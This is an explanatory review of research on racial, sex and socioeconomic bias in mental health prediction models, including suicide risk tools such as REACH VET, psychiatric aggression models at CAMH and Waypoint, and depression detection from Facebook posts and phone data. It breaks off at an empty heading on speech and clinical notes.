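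Santiago Papini and colleagues tested an existing regression model on 1,408,682 mental health visits by 254,777 patients at Kaiser Permanente Northern California (Healio, *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities*, 2023). The model predicted suicide attempts, fatal or not, within 90 days. Its AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little across racial and ethnic groups.

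At a false positive rate of 5%, sensitivity ranged from 28% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (interval 22% to 36%) to 48% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (35% to 60%). At a false positive rate of 1%, it ranged from 7% for patients of other or unreported race (4% to 10%) to 38% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (26% to 51%). American Indian and Alaska Native patients, for whom sensitivity was lowest at the 5% rate, also had the highest attempt rate, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits compared with 6.5 overall.

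The headline is accurate about AUC. But the model did not perform equally well across racial groups at a strict threshold, which a clinic has to use if it can call only a small share of its patients.

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts*, a preprint from the Boston hospital system Mass General Brigham, examines sex and race together. It covers about 1.2 million general outpatients, 13,098 psychiatric emergency patients and 7,825 psychiatric inpatients. The models predicted suicide attempts over 18 months and did consistently better for men than for women. Results by race alone were mixed. AUC was higher for white than for Hispanic outpatients, but in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients.

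Clearer patterns appeared when the researchers combined race and sex. Among general outpatients, the model did better for white men than for white or Hispanic women on all three measures (AUC, sensitivity and PPV). PPV was also higher for Black men than for Black women. An audit by race alone would have averaged men and women together and hidden these differences.

### Does the choice of outcome explain the difference?

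Coley's group predicted suicide deaths and found large gaps in performance between racial groups, while most of the studies that found smaller gaps predicted suicide attempts. The choice of outcome probably affects the size of the gap.

Suicide attempts give a model more examples to learn from than suicide deaths do. In the data that Shortreed and colleagues used, attempts followed 0.65% of mental health visits and deaths followed 0.023%, a ratio of about 28 to 1. A model trained on deaths has to learn mostly from White patients, who accounted for 68% of the pre-suicide visits in Coley's data, while Black patients accounted for 2%. Training on attempts gives a small group more influence on the model's weights and lets an auditor estimate more precisely how well the model works for that group.

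The two labels, suicide attempt and suicide death, also apply to different groups of people. American men died by suicide at about four times the rate of women in 2023, but women make up most of the patients with recorded attempts in some hospital data. A model that predicts attempts well may therefore be poor at identifying the people most likely to die by suicide.

Recording also differs between groups. An attempt enters the record only if the person reaches care and a clinician codes the injury as self-harm. A suicide enters it through a death certificate, and certifiers may be less likely to recognise suicides in some groups. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification*, a study of US deaths from 2003 to 2005, found that the odds of a death being recorded as an injury of undetermined intent, rather than as suicide, were 2.38 times as high for Black as for white people. When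 clinicians fail to record attempts, an audit of a model that predicts attempts can miss the same kind of problem.

The outcome can't be the whole explanation, though. Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on Coley's study, also predicted deaths within 90 days in *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits*. Their data covered seven health systems and 2,069,170 emergency visits with a mental health or self-harm diagnosis, 899 of which preceded a suicide. The regression had an AUC of 0.823, and the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk included 34.8% of the deaths. Performance was similar across racial and ethnic groups.

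One possible reason is that everyone in this study had just come to an emergency department with a recorded psychiatric problem, so their records may have been more alike across groups. Another is that the study had little ability to detect a difference between groups. If Black patients accounted for the same share of pre-suicide visits as in Coley's data, they would have made about 19 of those visits in the full sample.

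A model's fairness can also depend on which suicide deaths it is trained to predict. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model trained on firearm suicides with one trained on suicides by any method. The general model predicted firearm suicides better at the strictest threshold, and the firearm model predicted them better at looser ones. The firearm model was fairer by sex and by race and ethnicity at every threshold. A programme with so few places that it needs the strictest threshold might therefore have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

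### Two models in an American Indian population

National datasets include too few American Indian patients to show whether these models can work for them at all. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by using records from a place where American Indian patients are the majority. The records covered 16,835 adults and came from one unit of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to American Indian and Alaska Native people, in the southwestern United States. The White Mountain Apache Tribe approved the study. Of the patients, 324 had attempted suicide at least once and 37 had died by suicide. The researchers excluded visits at which staff could not realistically address suicide risk, such as vaccine appointments, which left about 331,600 visits to test.

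They tested models from two sources. Vanderbilt University had built a random forest with 713 predictors, many of them counts of billing codes. It had reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients in its validation sample. The Mental Health Research Network, which also funded Coley's study, had built smaller regressions for primary care patients, one for suicide attempts and one for suicide deaths. The researchers compared these models with the unit's existing screening. They counted a visit as caught by screening if the patient had a recent positive questionnaire, recently recorded suicidal thoughts or any earlier recorded attempt.

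| | Network's regressions | Vanderbilt's random forest | Existing screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, attempt within 90 days | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.66 (0.63–0.70) |
| AUC, death within 90 days | 0.86 (0.78–0.92) | 0.63 (0.46–0.80) | 0.48 |
| Share of pre-attempt visits in the top tenth of scores | 51.2% | 19.6% | – |
| PPV for attempts, at screening's sensitivity of about 37% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

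The network's regressions were clearly the better of the two, but the last row shows that the attempt model's flags were correct only about as often as screening's when the researchers set it to catch the same share of attempts. The model's advantage is that staff can lower its threshold, which could let them catch half of the pre-attempt visits if they were willing to review 61 flagged visits for each correct one. Screening has no adjustable threshold, and it caught none of the suicide deaths.

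Both suicide attempt models were poorly calibrated at first. After recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed rates, the calibration test no longer detected a problem.

Some of the models' most important predictors were much less important at the Indian Health Service unit. In the Vanderbilt model, body mass index fell from third in the original data to 810th, and age fell from first to twelfth. In the network's suicide attempt model, five of the ten most important predictors stayed in the top ten. Haroz and colleagues suspect that counts of billing codes reflect a particular health system's practices as well as patients' risk.

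This study showed that a published model can rank American Indian and Alaska Native patients well by suicide risk. It did not measure a performance gap between racial groups, because these patients made up 94% of those in the tested visits and there was no large comparison group. Any model that scores visits will also miss people who had no recent suitable visit. Of 36 suicide deaths with enough earlier data, only 18 came within 90 days after a suitable visit.

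The AUC of 0.86 for deaths in the southwestern Indian Health Service data is much higher than the 0.599 that Coley's group found for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and the two intervals do not overlap. The gap may partly reflect a difference in patients, since Coley's were all in outpatient mental health care, while the Indian Health Service data covered general patients. Ranking is easier in a general population because a depression diagnosis alone distinguishes many people at risk, and that diagnosis was the most informative predictor in the Indian Health Service data. Both estimates also depend on a handful of deaths.

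### A 2026 test in Massachusetts

*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tested the Mental Health Research Network's models at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. The data covered 755,322 primary care and mental health visits, 1,141 of which were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. About 84.5% of the visits were by white patients and 3.7% by Black patients.

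The published models performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental health care. The regression for primary care patients had an AUC of 0.81 for attempts in a mostly American Indian population but only 0.67 in a mostly white one. That difference is larger than most of the racial gaps described above, and in the opposite direction from what Coley's results would suggest. The populations are not strictly comparable, because the UMass researchers included only patients with a mental health diagnosis, which makes ranking harder. But the contrast shows how much a model's performance can depend on the health system and its records.

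Models trained on UMass's own data did much better, reaching an AUC of 0.98 in mental health care. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers appear to have split the data by visit rather than by patient, which would allow one person's visits to fall in both the training and test sets.

Josselyn and colleagues compared racial groups using the model with the highest sensitivity for each task. The false positive rate was low for both Black and white patients, but sensitivity was much lower for Black patients and in some tests was zero. They call this unfair treatment and regard it as consistent with earlier research. However, the comparison rests on very few cases. The primary care test set contained only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%, and the mental health test set contained twelve.

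Those numbers are far too small to show whether the models are worse for Black patients or safe for them. Sensitivity was also lower for Hispanic patients, who made about 13% of the mental health visits. That conflicts with the 2021 study, in which the regression had its highest AUC for Hispanic patients.

### REACH VET

Critics of REACH VET, the largest American programme, have objected to the weights in its formula rather than to measured errors. McCarthy describes how VA analysts built the model from monthly records from 2009 to 2011, using every patient who died by suicide and 1% of those who survived the month. They began with 381 variables and later used machine learning to cut these to 61. The programme selects the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk at each VA facility. Because the number of places is fixed, any variable that moves patients from one group onto the list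 moves other patients off it.

Being on REACH VET's list can make a difference to a veteran. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), by the US Government Accountability Office, found that REACH VET identified veterans whom VA's other screening programmes had not flagged.

In 2024 The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues, obtained documents on the model's 61 variables. Its investigation, published by The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), reported that the formula gave preference to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" and to no group of women. The formula also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. Matthew Miller, VA's director of suicide prevention, confirmed that the model treated being a man, and especially a white man, as more predictive than clinical factors known to affect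 women. He said VA had considered military sexual trauma but dropped it because it was not among the strongest predictors.

Neither side's argument settles whether the model was unfair. Male veterans do have a higher suicide rate than female veterans, so a formula that ignored sex could overstate women's risk and understate men's. But the small share of women among VA's patients, fewer than one in ten, weakens Miller's defence. A predictor that separates high-risk from low-risk women can add very little to accuracy across all patients, so a method that keeps only the strongest predictors for the whole group will tend to discard it. Joy Ilem of the advocacy group Disabled American Veterans pointed out that VA's own researchers had found different risk factors in women and men.

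A subgroup audit could settle much of this by comparing sensitivity by race and sex. VA has enough cases for one. In the 2018 data that Harris and colleagues analysed, an average of 2,236 patients a month attempted or died by suicide, and about 325 of them were in the flagged group. That study compared veterans by involvement with the legal system, not by race. VA declined to give reporters data on the veterans it had flagged and said it would share its monthly dashboard only through a formal records request.

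Disabled American Veterans had also criticised the model in March 2024 for using retired servicemen as its baseline. By October, VA was adding risk factors, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises the research behind the updated model, REACH VET 2.0. The developers used 650 predictors and data from 2016 to 2019 on more than 7 million veterans. They report "equitable performance across demographic groups", but the summary gives no figures for any group.

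VA's formula may still be unfair without race, because other variables can carry much of the same information. Removing race can also make predictions worse for some patients, as happened to Asian participants in the diabetes example. VA still uses the programme, and Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reported that it is in the agency's latest AI inventory.

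### Where the studies agree and disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Papini's group found that one model had similar AUCs across racial groups but unequal sensitivity. Coley's group found a moderate gap in AUC between Black and white patients and a very large gap in sensitivity. Similar AUCs are therefore little help in predicting which patients will get a call when staff can reach only a few per cent of them.

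The models also differ in which racial groups they perform worst for, so a gap in one model is weak evidence about another. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, performance was poor in Coley's data and sensitivity was the lowest of any group in northern California at one of two thresholds, but the network's regressions ranked patients well at the Indian Health Service unit. Performance for Hispanic patients was good in Coley's study and weaker in Boston and at UMass. For Black patients, the only large gap based on more than about a dozen cases was in Coley's study. In northern California, sensitivity at the 5% false positive rate was between 28% and 48% for every group, including Black patients.

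Missing data on race is a more consistent warning sign. Coley's models were poor at ranking patients with no recorded race by risk, and in northern California, sensitivity at the stricter threshold was lowest for patients of other or unreported race. The two categories are not identical, and a health system needs better records to know who is in them, but it can still count how many of these patients' suicide attempts its model misses.

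## Do models used in psychiatric hospitals and treatment services err against particular groups?

Some models do err against particular groups, but the direction of the error varies between models, and many of the reported gaps are based on very few patients. The main worry with suicide models was missed patients, but on a psychiatric ward, where a flag can lead to restraint or seclusion, it is often false alarms. The most detailed evidence on false alarms comes from the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH), a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto.

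### The Toronto model of aggression

*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* used the records of 17,703 patients who received acute care at CAMH between January 2016 and May 2022. The data covered 42,719 observation days, and the model predicted aggressive incidents from coded fields in the record. Once a patient had an incident, the researchers left out the remaining days of that visit. Only 4.3% of patients had an incident.

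The researchers tried seven kinds of model, and a random forest performed best, with an AUC of 0.812, which is a good result for this field. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Methods in Personalized Aggression Risk Prediction*, a systematic review, found AUCs from 0.61 to 0.87 and no type of model that consistently performed best.

Patients had picked their race or ethnicity from a long list, and the researchers merged the options into eight groups. They then compared the groups' false positive rates and sensitivity, the two parts of equalised odds. In the table, the incident column is based on patients, while the error rates are based on days.

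| Group | Patients | Had an incident | False positive rate | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 554 | 6.7% | 8.0% | 37.8% | 0.74 |
| Black | 2,065 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 0.78 |
| Indigenous | 480 | 2.9% | 5.5% | 31.1% | 0.86 |
| Mixed heritage | 475 | 3.2% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 0.70 |
| White | 8,595 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 30.7% | 0.82 |
| South Asian | 895 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 25.7% | 0.88 |
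| East and Southeast Asian | 1,073 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 23.8% | 0.85 |
| Latin American | 495 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 38.5% | 0.73 |

On 1,000 days without an incident, the model would wrongly flag Middle Eastern patients 80 times, Black patients 69 times and White patients 40 times. Compared with White patients, sensitivity was higher for Middle Eastern patients and slightly lower for Black patients. The model missed more than 60% of incidents in every group.

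The sensitivity figures for the smaller groups are unreliable. Only 37 Middle Eastern patients and 18 Latin American patients in the whole dataset had an incident. When the researchers split the groups by gender, sensitivity was 100% for South Asian women and 0% for Latin American women, a gap that mainly reflects how few incidents there were. The false positive rates are more reliable because they are calculated from days without an incident, which were the great majority.

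Middle Eastern men had the highest false positive rate of any combination of race and gender, at 9.3%, compared with 4.4% for White men. The rate for Middle Eastern women was 3.7%, close to the 3.5% for White women, so the gap between Middle Eastern and White patients comes almost entirely from the men. Black men (7.6%) and Black women (5.9%) both had higher rates than White patients of either sex.

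The widest gaps had to do with how patients reached the hospital and where they lived.

| Group | Had an incident | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived with police | 8.3% | 9.4% | 41.7% |
| Came on their own | 1.7% | 3.3% | 31.8% |
| Unstable housing or none | 6.5% | 8.3% | 45.8% |
| Supportive housing | 4.3% | 5.0% | 23.1% |
| Owned their home | 2.9% | 3.3% | 29.0% |
| Men | 5.0% | 5.4% | 32.1% |
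| Women | 3.3% | 4.3% | 34.3% |

The comparisons leave out patients whose details were missing. Race was missing for 17% of patients, housing for 21% and the route of admission for 29%. In each case, these patients were more likely than average to have an incident. As with the suicide models, patients with missing details may be among the groups that auditors most need to examine.

### Could unequal base rates explain the gaps?

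One could object that the gaps are weak evidence about the model because they follow from different base rates. Black and Middle Eastern patients had more recorded incidents, and by Chouldechova's identity, a model with the same PPV and sensitivity in two groups must have a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate.

The published results allow a rough test. The researchers gave each group's F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV, and PPV can be recovered from it:

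PPV = (F1 × sensitivity) / (2 × sensitivity − F1)

Chouldechova's identity then gives the base rate per day. The results are approximate, because the published figures are averages.

| Group | Days with an incident | PPV | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.5% | 16% | 4.0% |
| Black | 4.0% | 14% | 6.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 4.2% | 17% | 8.0% |
| Came on their own | 2.4% | 20% | 3.3% |
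| Arrived with police | 4.4% | 17% | 9.4% |
| Owned their home | 2.5% | 18% | 3.3% |
| Supportive housing | 2.3% | 10% | 5.0% |

The objection is quite persuasive for the racial gaps. If the model had the same PPV and sensitivity for Black patients as for White patients, the difference in base rates alone would give Black patients a false positive rate of about 6.5%, compared with the actual rate of 6.9%. For Middle Eastern patients, the same calculation gives 7.0%, compared with the actual 8.0%. A flag was also about equally likely to be correct in all three groups.

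Base rates explain only some of these differences. When a model ranks two groups equally well and staff use the same threshold for both, the group with more high-risk patients normally has higher sensitivity and more false alarms. Patients who arrived with police fit that pattern, but Black patients had more false alarms than White patients and slightly lower sensitivity. The model's AUC was also lower for Black patients, which suggests that it was worse at identifying which of them would become aggressive. But the difference in sensitivity is only about two percentage points and could be due to chance.

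Incident rates do not explain the higher false positive rate among patients in supportive housing. They had incidents on about the same share of days as home owners, but their false positive rate was one and a half times as high, and only about one in ten of their flags was correct. Patients of mixed heritage had fewer recorded incidents than White patients but more false alarms, although only 15 of them had an incident.

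Calibration within each group would help to settle the matter. The researchers plotted calibration curves for every group but included no calibration measure in their tables of group results. Staff could not have read the scores as probabilities. The model flagged patients who scored above 0.5, so at least half the flags would have been correct if the scores had been accurate, but only about one in six was. During training, the researchers had given extra weight to incident days, which is common when outcomes are rare and pushes scores up. Inflated scores can still be fair if the inflation is the same for everyone, so an auditor would need to check whether Black and White patients with the same score had incidents equally often.

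The gap would matter to patients even if base rates fully explained it. If staff secluded everyone the model flagged, then among patients who were not going to be aggressive, Black patients would be about 1.7 times as likely as White patients to be secluded on a given day. The base-rate explanation also depends on the incident records being correct, although ward staff decide what to record.

### How nurses' ratings compare

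The fair comparison for a model that predicts violence is with staff's current judgements, because a hospital without a model still has to judge who may become violent. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) examined nurses' ratings from 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients at CAMH between May 2016 and May 2022. The nurses used the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), a checklist of behaviours such as irritability and unwillingness to follow directions, to judge the risk of violence over the next 24 hours.

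According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), the ratings were correct in 76% of cases, most often because a patient rated low-risk had no violent incident. If incidents were as uncommon as in the larger CAMH dataset, rating every patient low-risk would have been correct more than 76% of the time. Accuracy was well below average for Black patients, those who arrived with police and those in supported or unstable housing.

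Dharma and colleagues looked especially at patients whom nurses rated high-risk but who did not become violent. In simple comparisons, these patients were more likely to be men than women, and more likely to be Black, Indigenous or Middle Eastern than White. Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients are three of the four groups for which the CAMH model later produced more false alarms than for White patients.

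The researchers then adjusted for all the factors at once, which means comparing patients who were alike in the other respects. The differences by race and gender shrank or were no longer statistically significant, but three other differences survived:

- Patients who arrived with police were 2.14 times as likely as those who came on their own to get a high rating with no violence afterwards (interval 1.92 to 2.40).
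- Patients in supportive or unstable housing were more likely to get one than home owners.
- Most diagnoses carried a higher risk than depression or anxiety. For bipolar, neurodevelopmental and neurocognitive disorders, the risk was about three times as high.

This is evidence against the simplest explanation for the racial gap, that nurses see two otherwise identical patients and rate the Black patient as more dangerous. It does not show that the ratings were fair to Black patients as a group. If police are quicker to bring in Black people than White people in the same condition, and nurses treat arrival with police as a sign of danger, Black patients will get more mistaken high ratings even though race has no separate effect in the adjusted analysis. Dharma and colleagues similarly conclude that police admission, housing and severe mental illness were the main drivers of the inequities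 they observed for minority patients. The error rates reported for the CAMH model are not adjusted for these factors, so they cannot show how much of its racial gap is due to them.

We can't tell from the two studies whether the model or the nurses treated patients more equally, because the studies covered different sets of patients and measured errors differently. A proper test would apply both methods to the same patients on the same days, with the threshold set so that each flagged the same number of people.

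Such a test would still need to account for a problem that affects both studies. When a nurse rates someone high-risk, talks to them and calms them down, no incident follows and the rating counts as a false alarm. Some apparent errors may therefore be cases where the nurse prevented an incident, and neither study's figures separate these from real mistakes.

### A second hospital, and the opposite error

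*Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME, a neural network at Waypoint, another large psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Waypoint treats both forensic patients (those held through the criminal justice system) and others. PRIME reads up to seven days of a patient's records and estimates the risk of an adverse event in the next 24 hours, including aggression, self-harm and suicide attempts. The researchers trained the model on records from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 900 patients from 2024, who had 2,106 events.

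PRIME missed a larger share of events among Black and First Nations patients than among White patients, with a sensitivity of 16% compared with 38%. The AUC was 0.69 for Black patients, 0.80 for First Nations patients and 0.84 for White patients.

The test data included only 73 Black and 19 First Nations patients. About 30% of all test patients had an event, so if that share held in every group, the results would depend on about 22 Black patients and six First Nations patients. Many patients had repeated events, so poor predictions for a few people could lower the figure for their whole group. The researchers did not report false positive rates by race. Lower sensitivity often comes with fewer false alarms, but with an AUC of 0.69, PRIME could have had higher rates of both missed events and false alarms for Black patients.

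The contrast with CAMH is a reason not to assume that ward models always exaggerate the danger from Black patients. The error at Waypoint also has a different consequence, because a patient who is about to self-harm may go without support if PRIME doesn't flag them.

PRIME ranked patients much better than the DASA ratings, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.61. The comparison favors PRIME, because nurses use DASA to predict only aggression, but PRIME's creators tested DASA against every kind of event. They gave no results for DASA by race, so it is unclear whether PRIME would widen or narrow the gaps that Black patients at Waypoint already face.

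VA has run REACH VET since 2017, so Dolatabadi and colleagues' statement that no machine-learning alert tools are in use in mental health settings is too broad. It does fit the evidence on hospital wards, where aggression models are still in research and nurses rely on checklists such as DASA. The Waypoint team next plans to run a live pilot in which PRIME would flag high-risk patients to staff. They also plan to work on the racial gaps, which would be best done before the pilot starts.

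### Predicting who will respond to treatment

Outside the wards, most models would guide help rather than restraint, so the main question is whether some groups get less accurate advice. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, built models that predict how people with psychosis will respond to antipsychotic drugs over three months. They used data from two clinical trials, one of 594 people with established schizophrenia and one of 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. A doctor might use such a prediction to offer earlier treatment with clozapine, the main drug for people whom other antipsychotics do not help.

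The models predicted remission better for men than for women. In established schizophrenia, balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of people with and without remission whom the model classified correctly) was 71.0% for men and 63.3% for women. In first-episode psychosis, it was 66.1% for men and 61.8% for women. The established group was more than 70% male, which may partly explain the difference. The paper also reports a sex difference in predicting symptom severity, but its text and table are inconsistent about which sex the model worked better for.

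Ethnicity made less difference. Balanced accuracy for remission was 69.5% for White patients and 66.7% for all other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.06). A small difference in predicting symptom severity was significant. The researchers had to combine all 210 non-White patients into one group, so a large gap for a particular ethnic group could have gone unnoticed. They could not make the comparison within the first-episode trial because about 96% of its participants were White.

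Coutts and colleagues calculated their P-values by treating 100 overlapping splits of the same patients as separate pieces of evidence, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The model's accuracy varied more between drugs than between demographic groups. In the first-episode trial, balanced accuracy was 75.0% for patients on haloperidol and 53.5%, close to guessing, for those on quetiapine. An auditor who compared patients only by sex and ethnicity would not have found that the model performed worst for those on quetiapine.

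### Screening children and adolescents

In *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025), Crowley, Parkin and colleagues linked health, education and social care records from Wales for 26,820 children aged 10 to 17 who had been in contact with social services. Their best model, a gradient boosting classifier (which combines many small decision trees), had an AUC of 0.75 but correctly identified none of the Black children who had a mental health problem.

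The researchers warn that the test data contained few children from many ethnic groups, and about 90% of the whole cohort was White. The choice of threshold probably also contributed. Only about one child in five had a recorded problem. When training some of the other models, including a logistic regression, the researchers gave these children extra weight so that the model would not label most children healthy. They did not do this for the gradient boosting model, which had low sensitivity in every ethnic group and for both sexes. A sensitivity of zero in a small group is much less surprising when the model misses most children with a recorded problem.

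Using the logistic regression instead would not have removed the problem. It found more of the affected children overall, and its AUC was only slightly lower, but it too was worse at predicting problems in girls and in Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children. Crowley and colleagues counted a child as having a mental health problem if a doctor had diagnosed one or if the child was receiving or waiting for specialist care. This label adds to the difficulty because children who never reached a service count as healthy, and the model learns to classify similar children as healthy too.

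A simpler kind of tool had a slightly wider gap in AUC between White and Black people than PRIME did. *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health* (Choi and Cohen, 2025) tested whether a count of abuse and neglect could identify clinically significant distress in 839 young people in the United States, most of whom had experienced maltreatment or were at risk of it. At age 12, a score based on the frequency of maltreatment had an AUC of 0.84 for White adolescents (interval 0.74 to 0.95) and 0.67 for Black adolescents (0.54 to 0.80).

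Only 11 White and 20 Black adolescents had the outcome, and Choi and Cohen had said they would treat any comparison with fewer than 20 cases in a group as exploratory. The gap had disappeared by age 16, when the AUC was 0.63 for White and 0.65 for Black adolescents. The AUC did not differ significantly between boys and girls at either age. By age 18, none of the scores predicted distress well enough to compare groups.

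Choi and Cohen suggest that screening should focus on emotional abuse, because they found no unfairness in that measure at age 12. But its AUC was 0.84 for White and 0.67 for Black adolescents, the same as for the score they judged unfair. With so few cases, a gap of that size may or may not be statistically significant. An auditor who mistakes a failure to detect a difference for proof that two groups get equal results will tend to clear a tool whenever the sample is small.

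### Readmission to hospital

In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) tried to predict which psychiatric patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They used 4,214 clinical notes on 3,202 patients at a New England hospital. They trained a logistic regression on the 5,000 most common words in the notes and repeated the training and testing on 50 different splits of the data.

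Words associated with psychosis were more prominent in the notes of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, while words associated with anxiety and chronic pain were more prominent in those of White patients. The model's error rate was highest for Black patients, but the differences between racial groups were not statistically significant. Women had a higher error rate than men, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

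The only significant difference was by type of insurance, which the researchers used as a rough guide to income. The model made more errors for privately insured patients than for publicly insured ones. When the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care at another hospital, the error rate was higher for publicly insured patients.

Base rates may explain that reversal. Chen and colleagues measured the share of all predictions that were wrong. For an uncommon outcome, this share tends to rise with the base rate, because a model that predicts the outcome for nobody is wrong once for every person who has it. Privately insured patients had more psychiatric readmissions, and publicly insured patients had more deaths in intensive care. In both datasets, the group with more cases had a higher error rate, so the finding may be weak evidence of whether the model served either group badly. Comparing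 sensitivity and false positive rates separately would have been more informative.

Readmission models may enter patient care sooner than aggression models. *Improved Outcomes in Mental Healthcare Using Artificial Intelligence* (Lustig, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes a CAMH project that aims to identify recently discharged patients at high risk of readmission and refer them to outpatient clinics that offer more intensive care. Because the project uses predictions to offer patients support, an audit should start with sensitivity in each group.

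## Are language models, and models that read posts, speech or phone data, biased too?

Some are, though the evidence is uneven. Models that look for depression in Facebook posts or phone data have worked less well for Black or low-income people. Several large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have given a different psychiatric diagnosis or treatment plan when researchers changed only the patient's race. Tests of newer LLMs in other branches of medicine have found small racial differences or none.

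The models in the previous sections mostly used coded records such as diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier admissions. A diagnosis code has one official meaning, although clinicians may misuse it more often for one group than another. Words, tone of voice and daily habits have no such agreed meaning. People from different cultures may describe despair differently, and a day spent travelling across town may be a sign of recovery in one person and of a stressful job in another.

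Race can also influence these models when no one has entered it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite research finding that LLMs made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that résumés still contained clues to applicants' identity after researchers removed identifying details. Deleting the race field may therefore make little difference to a model that reads text.

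### Depression in Facebook posts

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White, with similar ages and proportions of men and women in each group. Each participant completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, and shared their status updates.

Earlier research had found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. In this sample, that was true of White participants but not of Black participants, who used these words more overall, regardless of how depressed they were. The researchers also examined 23 topics (groups of related words) that expressed negative emotion and were linked to depression. For five of them, including self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, the link held only among White participants.

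The researchers then trained separate models on each group's posts and tested each model on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. BERT is an early language model that converts text into numbers.

| Training data and method | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users, word counts and topics | 0.392 | 0.132 |
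| Black users, word counts and topics | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| White users, BERT | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| Black users, BERT | 0.161 | 0.058 |

A correlation of 0.392 accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, and one of 0.132 for less than 2%. With 434 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on Black users' posts did not help, so the gap cannot be due only to a shortage of Black people in the training data.

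Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in words or tones of voice that the team did not measure. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests instead that people who expect prejudice may talk about their distress only in private, and not in public Facebook posts. If so, a model that read text messages or therapy transcripts might do better.

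Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, raised two technical objections. First, the models trained on Black users' posts did better on White users than on Black users, although a model normally does best on the group it learned from. Wang thought this cast doubt on the results, but with groups of this size, the difference between 0.204 and 0.126 could easily be due to chance. Second, the researchers used BERT only as a fixed source of features, and training it further for the task usually works better. Black users' posts may well contain signs of depression that these models missed. Even so, a clinic could have learned almost nothing about its Black patients from the models in the study.

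### Depression in phone data

In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) tried to predict depression from how people moved around and used their phones. They followed 650 Americans with Android phones for 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021. They recorded location and screen unlocks, and used the unlocks to estimate sleep. The outcome was a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a shorter version of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

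The best model had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. It was 0.50 among Black participants, 0.46 among people with family incomes below $20,000 and 0.45 among people without health insurance.

The researchers also used a measure much like the xAUC described earlier to calculate how often a depressed person from one group scored higher than a non-depressed person from any other group. The figure was 60% for people with the lowest incomes, 45% for those with the highest and 43% for people with jobs. A depressed person with a job was therefore more likely than not to rank below a non-depressed person without one, which means the model was to some extent ranking people by their circumstances rather than their mood.

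Adler and colleagues traced this to behaviours that are linked to less depression in one group and more in another. A regular daily pattern of movement was associated with less depression among people with family incomes of $60,000 to $99,999, but with more among those with incomes below $20,000. Heavy phone use in the morning was associated with less depression at ages 18 to 25 and more at ages 65 to 74. A model that isn't given a person's group has to treat the behaviour the same way for everyone, so it will be wrong for some people. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that poorer people who left home during the pandemic were often travelling to jobs that exposed them to infection.

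The group results are less certain than they look. Only 61 participants were Black and 22 were aged 65 to 74. The published intervals show how results varied when the researchers reshuffled the same 650 people, not how they might vary in a new sample. The model was also too weak to use for anyone, whereas assuming that each person would repeat their first questionnaire score gave an AUC above 0.80.

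### Speech and clinical notes

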